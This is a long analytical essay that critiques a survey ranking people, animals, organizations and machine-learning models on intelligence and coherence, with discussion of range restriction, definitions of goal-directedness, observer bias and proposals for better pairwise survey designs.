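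The list is a weak test of either idea, because cutting off the lower half of a range usually weakens a correlation. If intelligence and coherence had a correlation of -0.5 across all people, the correlation among the more intelligent half would be only about -0.33, even though the underlying relationship is the same. With a dozen or so people on the list, a correlation that size is easy to miss by eye and hard to distinguish statistically from zero.

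*Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* contains an extreme case. It compared a wearable monitor's blood-oxygen readings with those of a standard instrument in healthy young adults. After exercise, everyone's true level lay between 96% and 99%. This range was so narrow that the correlation would have been low however well the two instruments agreed, and changing one of the twenty readings by a few points changed the correlation noticeably. *A ratiometric-based measure of gene co-expression* quotes the medical statisticians Bland and Altman, who drew the general lesson that a small correlation in a restricted population is not good evidence that two things are unrelated.

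So the missing half of the range could explain a flat pattern among the humans, but it doesn't support Sohl-Dickstein's view. The people on the list were also famous, which pushes the correlation in the other direction. If either intelligence or steadiness of purpose can make someone famous, then famous people should show a negative correlation between the two even if people in general do not. A flat pattern could therefore result from a negative relationship weakened by the narrow range or a positive one cancelled by selection for fame, and we can't determine which from this list.

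On the plot of living creatures, the gap between humans and other organisms could produce a sizeable trend by itself. Suppose the plot contains equal numbers of people and other organisms, with no trend within either group, and the people average two standard deviations higher on intelligence and two lower on coherence. The correlation for the whole plot is then -0.5. This would look like a trend across dozens of creatures, but it would reflect only the raters' view that people are more intelligent and less coherent than other living things. Whether this happened in the survey depends on whether the animals and plants show a similar trend on their own.

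### Reanalyses that would help

Anyone could settle several of these doubts from the published rankings, without new raters. The simplest check is to recalculate the three trends with one rater left out at a time, which takes eleven runs. Leaving out each pair of coherence raters takes another fifteen. If the trends barely change, they don't depend on any one or two raters. If one of them collapses, the survey has mostly measured one person's idea of coherence.

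One could also correlate individual raters' scores instead of averages. Pairing each of the five intelligence raters with each of the six coherence raters gives thirty correlations within each category. These would be noisy, but if nearly all thirty were negative, then entities that almost any intelligence rater scored higher would tend to get lower scores from almost any coherence rater. A mixture of strongly negative and positive values would suggest that the raters had different ideas of coherence and that only some of those ideas support the hypothesis.

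Reliability should be calculated separately for each category. Two raters can agree well over all sixty entities because both rate the models below the animals, even if they disagree about every comparison between two animals. The trends are within categories, so how much noise has weakened them depends on how well raters agree within each category.

A plot of the humans alone is missing, and a plot of only the nonhuman animals and plants would also help. Because the lists are so short, a single entity, such as an oak tree or a chatbot, could account for most of a slope, so it is also worth refitting the slope with each entity removed in turn.

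Better error bars would help too. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new panels of raters from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the trend for each panel. Drawing new sets of entities in the same way would include the uncertainty from the short lists. This gives a range for the trend itself, which Sohl-Dickstein's bars around individual points do not provide. For the points, Gabbrielli and colleagues found that combining the scatter from several groups gives steadier estimates when the groups vary by similar amounts, but misleading ones when they don't. Here the amounts may well differ, because raters have less room to disagree about an entity they all put near the top of the list than about one in the middle.

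Anyone who reanalyzes the data should choose the analyses before looking at the results. Dropping raters, entities or whole categories can strengthen or weaken a trend in dozens of ways, and Motulsky warns that people who keep trying alternatives until they like the answer can't take it at face value. Adding raters until a trend appears is just as risky. In his simulations of two groups with no real difference, researchers who tested five measurements per group, and added five more up to twice if the result wasn't significant, found a "significant" difference 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Reanalysis also can't supply ranks for organizations that nobody thought to list or people the compiler omitted out of politeness.

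## What did the raters take "coherence" to mean?

The survey's downward trends could come from raters mistaking complexity for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein doesn't report asking them how they decided, so the best clues are the wording of his question, what readers noticed in the plots, and an older debate about when it makes sense to say that something has a goal.

### Three properties in one question

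Sohl-Dickstein's three phrasings describe different properties: fit to one fixed utility function, consistency of goals, and absence of self-undermining behaviour. In strict economic terms, the first two are closely related. A hospital treats patients, trains doctors and runs research. If it always trades these off at the same rates, one utility function can include all three, with a weight for each. But in the 2026 discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the sequel by Hägele and colleagues, a commenter expected the first two phrasings to make most raters picture something narrower, an agent that wants one specific, well-defined thing. By that standard, a thermostat is more coherent than Google. The commenter thought this might show only that intelligent agents can pursue more complicated goals, which would be unsurprising.

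The word "fixed" also requires that goals stay the same over time. Someone who wants to be a violinist at twenty and a surgeon at thirty may have consistent goals at each age but doesn't meet this requirement. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) allows for such changes. It describes a program that estimates whether a triangle moving among four coloured balloons is heading for one of them or just reacting to its surroundings. The program assumes that at step *t* the triangle has a 1 in *t* + 1 chance of switching to another balloon, so the chance at step 9 is one in ten. A triangle that rarely switches still counts as an agent, although any switch makes it less coherent under Sohl-Dickstein's first phrasing.

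Self-undermining behaviour is different again. The same 2026 commenter describes a person who keeps making a certain kind of commitment and then abandoning it, without learning from the record, so that their actions work against each other. By contrast, a retired teacher might garden, sing in a choir, mind her grandchildren and campaign against a new road. No short description covers her aims, but none of her activities interferes with the others. She would score badly on the first phrasing if a rater read it narrowly, and very well on the third.

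The opposite combination also exists. One reader of the 2023 post pointed out that a misplaced scent trail can make an ant walk in circles. The ant's behaviour perfectly fits the simple goal "stay on the trail", but the ant will starve if it keeps circling. A rater could reasonably rank that ant near the top under the first phrasing and near the bottom under the third.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

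The first phrasing looks the most precise of the three, but taken literally it gives every entity full marks, because Shah's function for the twitching creature has a counterpart for anything that acts. Let *h* be everything that has happened to an entity so far, and let *a* be a possible next action. Define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the entity would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

By this standard, even someone who keeps breaking the same promise counts as a perfect optimizer. The function explains nothing, because it only lists the entity's behaviour and assigns a 1 to each entry. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that the argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

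An obvious fix, which Ngo tried in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, not on how it got there. The traveller who pays for three taxis and ends up back in the same city then looks incoherent, as most people would want. But this also excludes some sensible goals, such as an author's wish that at least one person read her book every year for the next thousand years. You couldn't tell from the state of the world at any one moment whether she had succeeded.

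A deeper problem with the repair is that the traveller never returns to quite the same state, because they are older and have new memories. People ignore such details when they judge each other. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, your friends will call you inconsistent, even though you now remember refusing the first one. But an agent can care a great deal about that difference without violating any theorem. Ngo later lost confidence in the particular definitions he had used, but stood by the broad argument.

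To judge coherence, a rater has to decide which differences between situations matter to the subject. This is fairly easy when the subject is a person, because raters are people themselves. When the subject is a sloth, the rater has to guess which branches the sloth treats as interchangeable, and a wrong guess can make sensible behaviour look erratic.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point to everything that has inputs and outputs. We can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock aims to roll downhill or to convince everyone watching that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another. They conclude that we need an extra principle to pick out the meaningful goals, and that the choice of principle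 is arbitrary. "Arbitrary" seems too strong to me, because the principles differ in how well they predict behaviour, but different raters can certainly choose different ones.

They also argue that an entity's coherence depends on where we draw its boundary. One reader of the survey doubted that a single ant is coherent, since it relies so heavily on its colony. Raters who pictured a colony were judging a different thing from raters who pictured an ant on its own.

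In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to keep the idea from becoming trivial. One is to define utility over outcomes, such as whether a mouse gets its cheese, and leave out the mouse's own movements. The other is to penalize complicated utility functions.

Orseau and colleagues took the second route. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating something as having beliefs and desires makes sense when it helps us predict what the thing will do. They compare the best description of a system as a mechanism with the best description of it as the pursuit of a goal, and favour the shorter one:

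- A falling stone is easier to describe as a mechanism. "It wants to reach the ground" leaves its curved path unexplained, and Newton's laws predict the path directly.
- A thermostat is a borderline case. "Start heating when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple.
- AlphaGo's move-choosing network is easier to describe by its goal. As a mechanism it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

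In the theoretical version of their method, each extra bit in a description halves its starting probability. Suppose the only candidates are one mechanism and one goal, which both reproduce a system's behaviour exactly and take *m* and *g* bits to describe. The odds in favour of the goal are then 2^(*m* − *g*) to 1. They are even if the two descriptions are equally long, as they roughly are for the thermostat, and 1,024 to 1 if the mechanism takes ten more bits.

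So a careful rater who asks how well a utility function can explain an entity's behavior has to ask how short a utility function will do. The goal should be simple, but the entity can be as complicated as AlphaGo, which has a simple goal. A coin is a simple object, but no short utility function predicts how it will land.

### The charge that raters scored simplicity

Several readers suspected that the raters had missed this distinction. One gave the example of a ball rolling down a hill, which physicists can describe briefly and accurately as minimizing its potential energy. The reader thought people would naturally rate simple things as better examples of utility maximization, because simple behaviour is easier to describe as maximizing something.

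Another reader imagined a thirsty oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever, but the reader argued that it *feels* coherent because a model that predicts an oak tree reasonably well is simpler than one that predicts a rat. On this account, the raters ranked entities by how simple a workable model of each could be, even if the model contained no goals.

The lever test may seem unfair to a tree, which can't pull one, but the oak would probably fail a fairer test too. A third reader suggested letting the tree control the water through the flow of sap to one branch, and then looked up a review of experiments on learning in plants. The review described many negative results and some positive ones, which seem not to have replicated.

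In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah explains why such unfamiliar situations matter by comparing two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically under the normal rules, but if the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first still plays perfectly while the second loses to almost anyone. Shah thinks the point of attributing a goal to something is to predict what it will do in situations where nobody has seen it act.

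A thermostat resembles the program with the table. One reader objected to its place in the coherent corner of Sohl-Dickstein's square, because a reflex looks like pursuing a goal only under a narrow range of conditions. If you hold an ice pack against the sensor, the thermostat will keep heating a room that is already too hot. Still, few people would call it a hot mess, so it can do well on the third phrasing without the kind of coherence that matters to the argument about AI risk, which concerns what a machine would do with opportunities it has never had before.

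AlphaGo's position in the survey supports the charge. One reader complained that the results made an ant more coherent than AlphaGo, and the pseudonymous essayist gwern implied in another comment that a linear classifier had also scored higher. This ranking is hard to defend on the first phrasing, since few things pursue one fixed goal as plainly as a program that plays Go, but it makes sense if the raters scored simplicity. A general prejudice against models could explain why the ant scored higher than AlphaGo, but not why the classifier did, since it is also a model. Still, this is only one entity, rated by six people who often disagreed.

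### Why cleverer things might look messier

Other readers proposed ways in which intelligence could make an entity look less coherent without making its goals any less consistent.

One suggestion was that raters imagine each entity where they expect to find it. If intelligent entities operate in more kinds of environment, raters may mistake their more varied behavior for incoherence. Gwern replied that simpler entities often operate in more environments. Amoebas live wherever people do, including inside them, and at the bottom of ponds. Ants have spread over most of the world, and a single ant may leave the nest to forage and fight, while a sloth moves between branches in a few types of forest. Thermostats work in space probes and near deep-sea vents. Gwern also guessed that developers had put the small, old ResNet-18 into more kinds of device than CLIP, a more capable image model.

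These examples refute the suggestion if "environment" means a physical location, but they are less convincing if it means a situation that calls for a different response. An amoeba does much the same things in a pond as in a gut, whereas an office worker may negotiate a contract, comfort a colleague and repair a printer in one morning. Gwern similarly explained that intelligent entities behave in more varied ways, and that they accept the extra complexity because it gives them more power over their surroundings.

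A second suggestion is that an intelligent entity's typical performance may fall further below its best because it can do more things, and choosing well from many options is harder than choosing well from a few. We also judge its failures differently. If a person runs the heating with the window open, we blame the person for wasting heat, but we don't blame a thermostat in the same situation, because it could never have closed the window.

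The effect can appear even if the rate of mistakes stays the same. Suppose two creatures each get 99% of their decisions right, but one makes 5 decisions a day and the other makes 300. The first makes no mistakes on about 95% of days (0.99⁵), and the second on about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). Someone who remembers blunders will think the second creature is incoherent.

A formal measure can avoid this bias. MacDermott and colleagues score a system by how much better a goal predicts its choices than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. Scores add up over successive decisions, so a mouse that makes ten such choices can reach 6.9. An entity can therefore score higher on this measure if it makes more decisions or has more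 options in each. If the raters had judged coherence this way, a large set of possible actions would have helped the cleverer entities.

The reader who proposed the explanation about options also proposed one about generality. An entity with many goals and many routes to each is harder to predict than one that always takes the same route to the same goal. An observer who expects simple, predictable steps toward a goal will find the more general entity less coherent, even if it is more goal-directed. The reader thought both explanations worked best for comparing very different things, such as species, and was less sure that they applied when comparing people or organizations with each other. The two explanations would therefore leave much of the trend among organizations unexplained.

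Sohl-Dickstein raised a similar objection to his own result, that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and we simply understand fewer of a crow's actions. A crow that drops a stone, flies off and comes back may be carrying out a plan that observers don't recognize. MacDermott and colleagues describe the same problem with their measure, which can give a misleadingly low score if a system is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

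Better observation may not remove this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that we can't tell from behaviour alone how much of it comes from an agent's goals and how much from its flaws in planning. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this. Suppose a town council resurfaces a road and digs it up a month later. It may want smooth traffic and plan badly, or it may want to keep contractors busy and plan well. We need assumptions about what councils normally want to choose between these explanations, so a rater who calls the council incoherent is relying on such assumptions.

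Shah describes a habit that would have the opposite effect. People often credit things they can't explain with a purpose, as they once did with rain and wind, and stop once they understand the mechanism. By that logic, a mysterious crow should seem more purposeful than an anemone. Perhaps people see purpose in puzzling behaviour when it ends in an obvious success, and disorder when they can't tell what success would be. If so, Sohl-Dickstein's worry would be most serious for animals and organizations whose aims the raters didn't know.

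### The case that the raters saw something real

Another commenter in the 2026 discussion thought the raters had noticed a meaningful property, and probably agreed with most of their judgments. The commenter considered Google less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. Coherence in this sense is how well an entity's parts work together. The commenter suggested asking how much better the parts could work together, whether small rearrangements would bring large gains, and whether all the parts serve the same purpose.

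People can lose this kind of coherence as they learn. A student who memorizes theorems just well enough to solve the exercises gets better at mathematics. But if the student can't prove the theorems or see where else they apply, the new knowledge is poorly connected to the old. An infant can do perhaps five things, and nearly all of them help it get food or sleep. The same person as an adult may take up acrobatics without connecting it to anything else in their life.

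The commenter who had separated the three phrasings replied that the student's case is milder than that of the broken promises. The new theorems don't help the old knowledge as they could have, but they don't damage it, whereas a broken promise wastes the effort that went into making it. The first commenter agreed that the survey had mixed several notions together and that the list of questions about cooperation might have added more.

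The same commenter suggested "relative coherence" for how well an entity's parts cooperate compared with what small rearrangements could achieve, and "absolute coherence" for the ability to put many things together. Suppose a firm of ten people does 9 of the 10 units of work that perfect coordination would allow, while a giant firm does 4,000 of a possible 10,000. The small firm has higher relative coherence, at 90% against 40%, but the giant firm coordinates far more work. If the raters judged relative coherence, their ranking doesn't rule out that large organizations are much better at carrying out large plans.

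Google is an example slightly biased toward this view, because a small firm that later becomes famous was probably unusually well coordinated from the start.

The oak tree, however, fits this reading. Its roots, leaves and bark work together well, and no small rearrangement would obviously improve them, so it can rank high without learning to use tools. AlphaGo is harder to explain, because all its parts serve the purpose of winning, so it should have ranked high too. Cooperation between parts seems the more natural reading for people and organizations, while simplicity better fits the reported order of the models. The raters may well have used different ideas of coherence for different categories without noticing.

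### How the readings differ on a large bureaucracy

Imagine a customs service that has grown from ten officers to ten thousand. It once only collected duties, but now it also inspects food, searches for drugs and publishes trade statistics. It has a thick rulebook, and its departments cooperate well. The readings give different answers about whether it has become less coherent:

| What the rater judges | Rating after the growth | Reason |
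|---|---|---|
| Fit to one simple utility function | Lower | Four tasks take longer to describe than one |
| Consistency of goals | About the same | The four tasks don't conflict |
| Cooperation between parts | About the same | The departments still work together |
| Simplicity of the entity | Much lower | It has more people, rules and offices |
| Predictability | Possibly higher | Written rules make decisions easier to foresee |
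| Number of possible actions | Lower | It makes more blunders, even at the same error rate |
| How well outsiders understand it | Lower | Few outsiders know why it does what it does |

If the departments come into conflict, and food inspectors start to hold up cargo that the duty collectors have promised to release quickly, the ratings for consistency and cooperation should drop sharply, but the rating for simplicity should hardly change. Researchers could therefore include both versions of the service in a survey to test whether raters take "coherence" to mean simplicity or one of the other two.

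The raters put the US Congress near the bottom, but this doesn't show which meaning of "coherence" they used. Congress is complicated, has many aims and contains two parties that try to defeat each other's plans, so it would rank low on almost any reading except perhaps predictability. Ratings of a large, well-run agency would be more informative, as would comparing different kinds of raters. If outsiders mark the customs service down because they don't understand it, a customs officer should rate it higher than a neuroscientist would.

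## Do such ratings report behaviour or prior belief, and could a better survey tell?

The survey's raters probably had little direct experience of most of the sixty entities. A neuroscientist who ranks a customs service, for example, has probably never worked in one. The raters got only a list of names and a question, with no footage of the sloth or sample of GPT-3's writing, so unless they looked something up, they based every ranking on what they already believed. Statisticians call a belief held before seeing the evidence a prior.

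Some of these priors rested on real knowledge, since all eleven raters knew machine-learning models well. Even so, Gwern thought nobody in the survey was qualified to say what ResNet-18 wants or how coherent an agent it is compared with CLIP, and also found it absurd to ask whether ants are more consistent than sloths. A researcher may know how often ResNet-18 labels a picture correctly, but has to invent a way to infer its goals from that, and then do the same for CLIP. The complaint is weaker for organizations, because anyone who follows the news has seen Congress pass some bills and abandon others.

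The rater who ranked every organization above every individual used a rule that required no facts about any particular organization. Sohl-Dickstein doubts the rule and quotes Terry Pratchett's joke that a mob's IQ is that of its dumbest member divided by the number of people in it. A rater who believed this would have ranked the organizations lowest, also without needing to examine any of them.

### What hiding the hypothesis leaves in place

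The raters didn't know what Sohl-Dickstein expected, so they couldn't try to please him or prove him wrong. But they still had their own opinions, perhaps that big companies are dysfunctional or that neural networks are brittle, and both groups may have shared them.

Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024), in *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, tried to influence students' expectations by emailing half the class a story about a flock of starving pigeons and the other half a story about overfed ones. The students then all watched the same 62-second video and counted the pecks of two birds of their choice. Of the 81 students, 24 said they expected the opposite of what their story implied. The counts did not clearly differ by story, but they did differ by stated expectation. Students who expected hungry pigeons counted about 11.4 pecks a minute, and those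 who expected full ones counted about 4.1 fewer. A random sample of the flock averaged 1.3 pecks a minute.

This result is weaker than it looks. The students seem to have stated their expectations after the video, so some who had just counted a lot of pecks may have decided that they had expected hungry birds. Only the stories were assigned at random, and they had no clear effect.

Other experiments give firmer evidence. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* recounts how the psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave students rats to train in the early 1960s. He told some students that their rats came from a "bright" strain and others that theirs were "dull", though he had picked all the rats at random from one colony. Every group with "bright" rats got better results. The students may have improved those rats' performance by training them more patiently, whereas a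 person sorting a list of names cannot affect how the subjects behave. Keaney and colleagues summarize an experiment that removes that possibility by having observers watch the same farm animals. Those who believed the animals had grown up in stressful conditions reported more signs of stress.

According to *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, this kind of bias is more likely when the variable is not clearly defined, the subject is hard to perceive and the assessment is subjective. The coherence question meets all three conditions. Even trained biologists who watch real animals are susceptible. In a comparison of evolutionary biology experiments cited by Keaney and colleagues, researchers reported effects 27% larger in the expected direction when they knew which animals had received which treatment.

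### Judging minds from a name and a picture

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) is the best-known study of how people compare very different minds. It analysed 2,399 completed online surveys from 2,040 people, mostly Americans, with an average age of 30. Each survey covered thirteen characters: seven living humans, from a seven-week fetus to the respondent, plus a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet that responds to people with facial expressions and babbling. Respondents compared the characters two at a time, in all 78 possible pairs, on a five-point scale. Eighteen versions of the survey each asked which character had more of one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, and six others asked for personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked better.

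Gray and colleagues averaged the answers and found two groups of capacities that rose and fell together across the thirteen characters. Hunger, fear, pain and eight others formed "Experience", which accounted for 88% of the variation. Self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought formed "Agency", which accounted for another 8%. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience.

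The Agency group is awkward for the hot mess hypothesis, because it puts thought and memory, which resemble intelligence, together with self-control and planning, which resemble coherence. The supplement by Gray and colleagues gives each capacity's loading, meaning its correlation with each of the two dimensions. Multiplying the loadings of two capacities on each dimension and adding the products gives the approximate correlation between the capacities. For thought and self-control it is

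0.73 × 0.97 + 0.68 × 0.18 ≈ 0.83.

So people believed that the characters who were better at thinking also had much more self-control. Sohl-Dickstein's raters saw the opposite pattern, even though a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior" sounds like a failure of self-control.

The two results don't strictly conflict. Several of Gray and colleagues' characters, such as the fetus and a man in a persistent vegetative state, can hardly think or restrain themselves, which guarantees a strong positive correlation between the two. The study also used only thirteen characters, three of them animals, which is too few to show what happens between an ant and a crow. Still, the contrast suggests that the direction of the trend may depend on the wording, because people may favour the adult human when they think about restraint but the ant when they think about a single fixed goal.

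The same supplement has direct evidence that prior beliefs affect such judgments. Republicans rated the robot and the chimpanzee lower in Agency than Democrats did, and strongly religious people rated the chimpanzee and the dog lower. The animals' behaviour can't explain these differences, because all respondents saw the same photographs and short descriptions. The effect is modest, though. Of 234 comparisons between groups of respondents, 23 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 12.

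Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, consider it premature to conclude that people divide mental life into just these two parts. Their objection doesn't affect the correlation between thought and self-control, which depends only on the averages. But averages over many people, including the averaged ranks in Sohl-Dickstein's plots, can show a tidy pattern that few individuals have in mind.

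### Do ratings of intelligence match tests?

Prior beliefs can be accurate. The raters may never have tested a crow but may have read about people who did. So it matters how well ratings of intelligence agree with ability where researchers have measured it.

People's ratings of other people's intelligence agree moderately with test scores. *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives some figures. Ratings by husbands and wives had a correlation of 0.6 with their partners' scores on an intelligence test, which accounts for 36% of the variation in scores. For ratings by acquaintances the correlation was only 0.3, which accounts for 9%. For ratings by strangers who had watched a short video of the person reading a script, it was 0.38. The survey's raters knew the people on their list as public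 figures, which is probably more like knowing an acquaintance than a spouse.

When people rate animals, they seem to rely partly on how closely a species is related to us. In *Into the Animal Mind*, Callahan, Satterfield and Zhao (2021) showed each of 2,342 Americans a picture and the common name of one of 36 wild species and asked them to rate its abilities from 0 to 10. For cognitive traits such as solving problems and remembering, mammals averaged 6.8, birds 5.8, invertebrates 4.8, and reptiles, amphibians and fish between 3.6 and 3.9. Callahan and colleagues didn't correlate these ratings with test scores, but they point out that birds' lower ratings clearly don't match the evidence for parrots and crows, which have performed as well as primates across a variety of cognitive tests.

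Experts may know about such exceptions, but often from the same sources as everyone else. *A Global Survey on the Perception of Conservationists Regarding Animal Consciousness* (2025) reports that respondents ranked the raven and the octopus higher than their place in the traditional ladder of nature would predict. It suggests that respondents relied on widely reported findings as much as on their own experience. The raven has a reputation for cleverness that the house sparrow, a bird of the same order, lacks. The survey asked about consciousness, but the same concern applies to ratings of intelligence, because a neuroscientist asked about crows is likely to remember the same famous experiments as everyone else.

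The intelligence raters agreed fairly well with one another, but that agreement could come from shared prior beliefs rather than observed behaviour. In *Human Perceptions of Canine Intelligence*, researchers asked people to picture a smart dog or a dumb dog and rate it on fifty items. The participants agreed strongly about dogs they had only imagined, so their agreement reflected a shared stereotype.

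Experts can also genuinely agree, but only about a narrow trait. The psychologist Stanley Coren surveyed 199 dog-obedience judges about how breeds compare in "working intelligence", or how well a dog follows orders, and ScienceAlert reports that he found their answers remarkably consistent. The University of Helsinki's *Dog breeds differ from each other in their cognitive traits* reports that researchers in Finland tested more than 1,000 dogs from 13 breeds and found breed differences in several distinct traits, including problem-solving and inhibitory control. A single ranking can't represent all of these traits. The judges had at least watched many dogs follow orders, the behaviour they were rating. Sohl-Dickstein's raters had that advantage only for some of the models and perhaps for a few organizations.

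Ratings of intelligence probably reflect partly how capable the entities are, and partly how famous they are and how much they resemble humans. Ratings of coherence are harder to check. There are standard tests of memory and problem-solving for many animals, but no accepted test of coherence, so raters can't have read the results of one.

Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Changing minds about minds*, think this problem affects any rating on a subjective scale. If people rate how much a pig can think, from "not at all" to "very much", there is no correct answer to compare their ratings with, so no rating can be right or wrong. They therefore tested how people change their ratings when they receive evidence. A participant might say there is a 60% chance that pigs have empathy, then get a hint that pigs do, knowing that two hints in three are accurate. The participant's initial odds were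 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The hint is twice as likely to be right as wrong, so it should double the odds to 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance. Someone who moves only to 65% has given the hint too little weight.

Across five studies with 2,417 people, participants changed their views too little after hints that animals have mental capacities and too much after hints that they don't. The bias was weaker when the hints concerned humans. Giving raters more facts may therefore not fix the survey, because they may weigh a fact differently if they can see whether it is about a pig or a person.

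### Two entities at a time

Sohl-Dickstein ended his post with a list of improvements. One was to stop asking people to sort sixty names and to show them two at a time instead, with a question such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. David Dohan, one of the volunteers, suggested turning the answers into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If one entity's score is *D* points higher than another's, the predicted share of choices in its favour is

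1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

When two entities are 100 points apart, about 64% of choices favour the higher-scoring one. The share rises to 76% at 200 points and 91% at 400.

The scores start equal and change after every choice. Suppose the ant has reached 1,500 for coherence and the sloth 1,400, and the next rater picks the sloth. Under the formula, the sloth had only a 36% chance of being picked. If at most 20 points can move per choice, the sloth gains 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 points and the ant loses as many. If the rater had picked the ant, only 7.2 points would have moved. Updating after every choice suits chess, where players improve and recent games should count for more. An ant's coherence doesn't change during a survey, so it would be better to collect all the choices first and then find the scores that fit them best.

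Unlike average ranks, these scores show how far apart the subjects are, and they depend less on which other names are on the list. But if the ant is chosen over the sloth 64% of the time, every rater may be wavering, or 64% of raters may always pick the ant while the rest always pick the sloth because they understand "coherent" differently. Showing some pairs to the same rater twice, a week apart, would distinguish these cases.

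Pairwise choices can also show whether coherence fits on a single scale. If the ant leads the sloth by 100 points and the sloth leads Congress by 100, about 76% of raters should choose the ant over Congress. If only half do, no set of scores can fit all three results. Individual raters may also have preferences that form a cycle. A rater might choose an ant over a charity because its aims are simpler, the charity over a chess program because it adapts better, and the chess program over the ant because ants sometimes walk in circles. Raters can't record such a cycle when they sort a list, so the 2023 data can't show whether any of them had one.

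Sixty entities make 1,770 pairs. At ten seconds each, one person would need almost five hours to compare them all, and about a quarter of the surveys started on Gray and colleagues' site were left unfinished with only 78 pairs. However, no one person has to answer every pair, and most pairs aren't worth asking about. If the four lists were equally long, 1,350 of the 1,770 pairs would compare entities from different lists, such as an oak tree with a bank. Without those pairs, researchers could double every list to thirty names and still have only 1,740 pairs. Thirty names per list is a sensible target because a true correlation of -0.5 has an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance with about 29 entities. To keep people and other organisms on one plot, as Sohl-Dickstein did, researchers would have to add back some pairs that link those two lists.

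If 200 people each judge 100 of the 1,740 pairs, each entity takes part in about 333 choices. Six sorted lists of sixty contain about as many comparisons per entity (6 × 59 = 354), but they come from only six people. Unlike the old design, the new one would reduce the influence of any one person's idea of coherence, though not of an idea that all 200 share.

### Different questions for different raters

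Sohl-Dickstein also proposed deliberately varying the definition of coherence. He thought finding one wording that people agree on wouldn't be enough, because researchers would still want to know how each interpretation changes the trend. They could randomly assign each rater one wording. One group might choose which entity comes closer to pursuing a single fixed goal, another which one less often undoes its own work, and a third which one is better at restraining its impulses, as in Gray and colleagues' survey. A fourth group could choose the entity whose behaviour is simpler to describe. If the scores from the first group nearly matched those from the fourth, that would strongly suggest that raters confuse coherence with simplicity.

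He suggested also rating other attributes, such as trustworthiness, benevolence and the capacity to do damage. This would help to detect whether a rater's general liking or dislike affects every answer. Gray and colleagues found that respondents liked characters more if they scored high on either of the two dimensions. Raters who find a company sinister might similarly rate it as less coherent, however it behaves.

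Pairwise questions would also let raters stay within their own field. An entomologist could compare ants with wasps, and a political scientist could compare parliaments. Some raters would still have to compare entities from different fields. If the entomologist judges only insects and a primatologist only monkeys, nothing links the two sets of scores to a common scale. Specialists may also be fond of their subjects. In Callahan and colleagues' study, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about wildlife rated animals' abilities higher, and dvm360, a veterinary trade publication, reports a survey in which owners who felt close to their dogs thought more highly of the dogs' abilities. Fondness for insects matters less when both entities in a pair are insects, which is another reason to keep most comparisons within a category.

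Sohl-Dickstein's last proposal for the human survey was preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data. Leach and colleagues set a good example. Before their first two studies, they simulated 10,000 samples to find how many participants they needed, settled on 400 for each study, and published their rules for excluding people. A new coherence survey should also commit in advance to one wording as the main test. Four wordings and three categories give twelve trends to test, and if coherence were unrelated to intelligence, twelve independent tests would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result.

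### Taking the names away

None of these changes gives raters any behaviour to judge. To do that, researchers would have to show them records of what each entity did, with its name removed. The record might describe a day's foraging for an animal, stated plans and what was done about them over the next five years for an organization, and twenty answers to the same request for a language model.

AI Impacts tried this for intelligence in its 2019 study. It chose two pairs of animals, each a primate and a parrot with similar numbers of neurons. The squirrel monkey and the blue and yellow macaw have a little over 3 billion each, and the owl monkey and the grey parrot have about half as many. Researchers summarized how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild and removed, where possible, any detail that would reveal whether an animal was a bird or a primate. In the final version,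 77 online participants rated the behaviour. They rated the two animals with more neurons higher, mainly because those two use tools, but didn't consistently rate primates above birds.

Callahan and colleagues' participants, who saw names and pictures, rated mammals a full point above birds. Comparing this result with the AI Impacts study doesn't establish that the mammals' lead comes from the label, because the two studies used different species and questions, and AI Impacts described its own results as quite noisy. Testing this would require asking the same question about the same species with and without names.

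The records can also be biased. AI Impacts found that scientists who study primates write at length about calls and their meaning, while those who study birds treat them casually, so even a summary without names reflects the observers' interests. It also counted a lack of reported tool use as an absence of tool use, although grey parrots do use tools in captivity. When students chose which pigeons to watch in Keaney and colleagues' study, only 10% of the birds they picked never fed during the video, compared with 34% in a random sample. Researchers should therefore pick the recorded days or decisions at random, because people who look for typical behaviour will pick what they already think is typical.

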